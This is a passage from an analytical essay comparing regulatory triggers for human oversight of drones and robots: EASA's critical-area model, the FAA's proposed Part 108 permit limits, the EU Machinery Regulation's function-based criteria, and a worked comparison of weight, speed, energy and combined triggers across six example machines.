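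EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) explain why a drone's dimensions matter. Each size class has a "critical area", the patch of ground on which a crash could hit a person. It is 6.5 m² for drones of up to 1 metre, 65 m² up to 3 metres and 650 m² up to 8 metres. Multiplying this area by the population density gives the average number of people a crash would hit if everyone were outdoors. That average is 0.03 both for a 1-metre drone over a town with 5,000 people per square kilometre and for an 8-metre drone over countryside with 50.

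The basic model calculates the area by assuming that the drone glides down at 35 degrees. The drone can hit a standing person over the last 2.6 horizontal metres before it touches the ground, along a strip as wide as the drone plus the person. Larger drones then slide, and the model includes the slide until the drone's kinetic energy falls to 290 J, which it treats as the non-lethal limit for a blow to a limb. This is over three times the 80 J limit for a blow to the head in the EU's drone classes. The higher limit makes sense because a sliding drone mostly hits legs.

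Kinetic energy has little effect on the size of the area a crash affects. For helicopters and multirotor drones that fall steeply, EASA multiplies the area of a circle around the drone by a factor that rises from 2.3 at 12 kJ to 7 at 3,125 kJ, so a 260-fold increase in energy only triples the area.

An operator can also show by calculation that the standard class is too strict. In EASA's example, a drone 3.4 metres across falls in the 8-metre class, with a critical area of 650 m². The area calculated from the drone's own design and speed is only 62 m², so the operator may use the 3-metre class. This is an easier form of step 6, because it takes a calculation rather than a crash test.

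SORA would account for a danger that a weight limit misses, such as a light drone with long wings over a busy street. But the critical area mainly measures how many people a crash would hit, not how badly it would injure them. The ground risk class also helps determine how much evidence of safety the operator must provide, but it doesn't determine whether a human oversees the flight.

### America's proposed rule for flights out of sight

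US drone operators currently need an FAA waiver or exemption to fly beyond their line of sight, according to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026). For exemptions, the FAA explains, the law requires the government to consider a drone's size, weight and speed together with its nearness to airports and populated areas. The law gives no formula for combining these factors.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, known as Part 108, that would replace most of this case-by-case work. It would cover drones that weigh up to 1,320 pounds (600 kg), including their load, and fly at up to 87 knots (45 m/s). Operators could get a simple permit for lower-risk flights but would need a certificate for the rest. The table gives some of the permit limits from DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025).

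| Type of flight | Maximum weight | Maximum fleet | Highest population category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 55 lb (25 kg) | 100 | 3 |
| Aerial surveying | 110 lb (50 kg) | 25 | 3 |
| Demonstrations | 110 lb (50 kg) | 50 | 2 |
| Agriculture | 1,320 lb (600 kg) | 10 | 1 |

The FAA would base the five population categories on LandScan USA, a population map from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, according to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025). Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* gives the boundaries, which appear to refer to the number of people in one cell of the map. Category 1 is more than a mile from any group of 10 or more people. Category 3 is within a mile of a group of at least 25, and Category 5 is within half a mile of at least 2,500, usually a city centre.

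A farm drone may therefore weigh 24 times as much as a delivery drone under the same kind of permit. At the weight and speed caps, it would have about 600 kJ of kinetic energy, nearly five times as much as a robotaxi at 25 mph, but it would have to stay over almost empty land. A map of typical population can't show a street festival, so the proposal separately bans flights over large open-air gatherings.

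The fleet limit is unusual among rules for machines. It partly addresses the danger of many machines failing at once, as driverless cars did in the San Francisco blackout. However, it counts one operator's drones rather than all the drones that run the same software.

Operating beyond the permit limits would bring more scrutiny of the operator. Certificate holders would need a training programme and a formal safety management system. FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes a "flight coordinator" who would oversee the drones directly and step in if necessary, but wouldn't need a pilot's certificate. According to Pilot Institute, one coordinator could monitor several drones, and the manufacturer would have to state how many. It is sensible for the manufacturer to set this number, because it depends more on how much help a drone needs than on its weight.

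The rule was still not final on 3 December 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that it had been under White House review since 10 July and that the legal deadline was 7 December. The FAA had already missed an April deadline set by executive order. In January it reopened comments on a contested part of the proposal, which would require some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones. The final limits may differ from those in the table.

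### Listing functions instead of sizes

Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, whether an AI-controlled machine needs special care depends on what its software does, not on its weight or speed. Mahler explains that an outside body must assess a machine's safety components if they use machine learning, show "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and perform a safety function. An emergency stop that relies on machine learning could need this assessment whether it is on a 3 kg robot or a 3-tonne one.

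The regulation also requires autonomous mobile machinery either to stay within a set zone or to detect obstacles, depending on the risk assessment. In Mahler's hospital example, a transport robot might stay in the laboratory wing, while a robot in the public corridors would have to detect people. The requirement therefore also depends on exposure, but the manufacturer assesses it instead of taking it from a population map.

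However, according to Mahler, the regulation requires a supervisory function but leaves the conditions for using it to other laws, standards or the manufacturer's instructions. A legislature that wanted to make human supervision compulsory would still have to write its own trigger.

According to Liu, the regulation's general application date is still 20 January 2027, and the extra requirements for AI are due by August 2028. Before the EU amended the AI Act in 2026, Perlo and colleagues complained that the overlap between the two laws created "confusing and tangled requirements".

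A list of functions can catch a light machine with unpredictable software, even if SORA and Part 108 would put that machine in a low class if few people were near. But it misses a heavy machine that runs a simple fixed program in a crowd, which an exposure rule would catch. A machine's functions are also easier to dispute than its mass. The regulation doesn't define how behaviour has to evolve, so a manufacturer might argue that the list doesn't cover software that stopped learning before it was sold. The list also applies only to machines within the regulation's scope, which excludes certain vehicles and household appliances, and robots in amusement parks.

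### Six machines, four triggers

The table shows the results of applying four invented triggers to six machines. Three triggers use one measure each: a weight of 500 kg, a speed of 5 m/s (11 mph) or 100 J of kinetic energy. The fourth, the combined trigger, applies when people can come within the machine's reach with no barrier in the way and the machine either could release 100 J by moving or falling, or carries an exposed blade, hot liquid or dangerous chemical. "Missed" and "false alarm" mark the wrong results.

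| Machine and place | What an overseer could usefully do | Weight | Speed | Energy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 249 g drone with guarded propellers, 19 m/s over a park (45 J) | Very little in the time available | Left alone | False alarm | Left alone | Left alone |
| 15 kg arm slowly slicing bread beside café staff (under 1 J) | Stop it when a hand comes near | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
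| 40 kg delivery robot, 6 mph on a sidewalk (144 J) | Stop or steer it remotely | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| 70 kg humanoid, standing among shoppers (0 J) | Decide beforehand where it may go | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| 2,000 kg robotaxi, 25 mph in a city (125 kJ) | Advise it after it has stopped | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| 36-tonne truck, 65 mph on a highway (15 MJ) | Deal with a fire or breakdown, if on board | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |

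The speed trigger gives four wrong results, the weight trigger three and the energy trigger two. All three miss the bread-slicing arm, because the danger comes from its blade. They also miss the humanoid, which has no kinetic energy until it falls and then releases about 620 J. An energy trigger would apply only once the robot was already falling, about a second before it hit somebody.

Some of these judgements are debatable. A rigid object with the drone's 45 J could seriously injure someone. But the drone covers 38 metres in the two seconds a remote human might need to react, so a crash test or a lower speed limit would protect bystanders better than a supervisor. The café would also do better to put a guard around the blade, and would need an overseer only if the guard made the job impossible.

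The combined trigger's perfect score is weak evidence in its favour, because it is easy to fit a rule to six known machines. The trigger would miss a small household robot that picked up bleach by mistake, because the robot would not have been carrying a dangerous chemical when its owner checked the rule. It would also raise a false alarm over a robot that lifted a 15 kg bale of pillows by a metre, which stores 147 J of energy.

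### What a better fit costs

A buyer can look up a delivery robot's weight before buying it, but whether the combined trigger applies depends on where the robot goes. The oversight duty could begin when the robot left a locked yard and end when it returned. The company would need to schedule supervisors by route and time of day, and the legislature would have to decide what happens when a crowd appears on a normally empty route.

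An inspector's job also becomes harder, because police can weigh a robot but can't measure how many people it passed that morning. Part 108 would address this by requiring operators to record every flight path. In EASA's model for steep falls, an operator may have to keep the drone above a minimum height to qualify for the smaller critical area, and somebody then has to check that it stays there.

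Each condition added to a trigger gives inspectors another chance to make a mistake. If they judge each of three conditions correctly 95% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they judge all three correctly only 86% of the time.

Case-by-case approval fits each operation best but takes the most work. Pilot Institute describes a pipeline operator that has to keep 20 separate waivers for its inspections. Fixed categories save much of that work, but they can be too strict for operators who already fly safely under waivers. Zoldi, in *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*, reports that the proposed population categories were among the provisions that worried people at an industry meeting. Drone companies naturally prefer looser limits, but their flight records could show whether a category is too strict.

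A large manufacturer can spread the cost of proving safety by crash test over thousands of machines, but a small one may be unable to afford the tests and have to accept the standard class even if its design is safer.

### In favour of a crude weight limit

Weight does much better in the six-machine comparison with a lower threshold of 15 kg. It then gets all six right, which no speed or kinetic energy threshold can do. This is partly luck, because the only machine in the table that doesn't need an overseer is also the lightest. The same trigger would wrongly require oversight of the 900 kg shelf carrier in its locked hall and of many robot lawnmowers.

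Weight also has advantages as a trigger that don't depend on luck. Heavy machines tend to be dangerous in several ways at once. They can crush people against walls or run them over, they take longer to stop, and they do more damage to other vehicles. Weight is a rough guide to all these dangers, while transferred energy precisely measures only one. A weight trigger also applies to a machine that is standing still, and a software update can't change a machine's weight.

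A simple rule may also prevent more injuries because more people obey it. Suppose a refined trigger picks out 80% of the machines that need oversight, but only 70% of their owners understand it and comply. It would then cover 56% of those machines. A weight limit that picks out only 60% of them, but has 95% compliance, would cover 57%. These percentages are invented, but it seems quite possible that compliance would differ that much between a rule that fits on a label and one that needs a population map.

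The argument for a simple limit is strongest when a technology is new and the duty is light. Until there is good data on collisions or exposure, a regulator who adds conditions based on them is mostly guessing, and the added precision is false. If exceeding the limit only means registering the machine and naming someone who can stop it remotely, the rule puts little burden on the owner of a machine that didn't need oversight. California's graded test miles are a heavier duty, but still a temporary one.

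The case for a weight limit is much weaker when the duty costs $30 for every hour a machine runs. A weight limit also doesn't protect people near a light machine with a blade. A legislature could cover many of those cases by adding a short list of dangerous tools and loads to the limit. An inspector can see a knife or a pan of hot oil as easily as read a scale.
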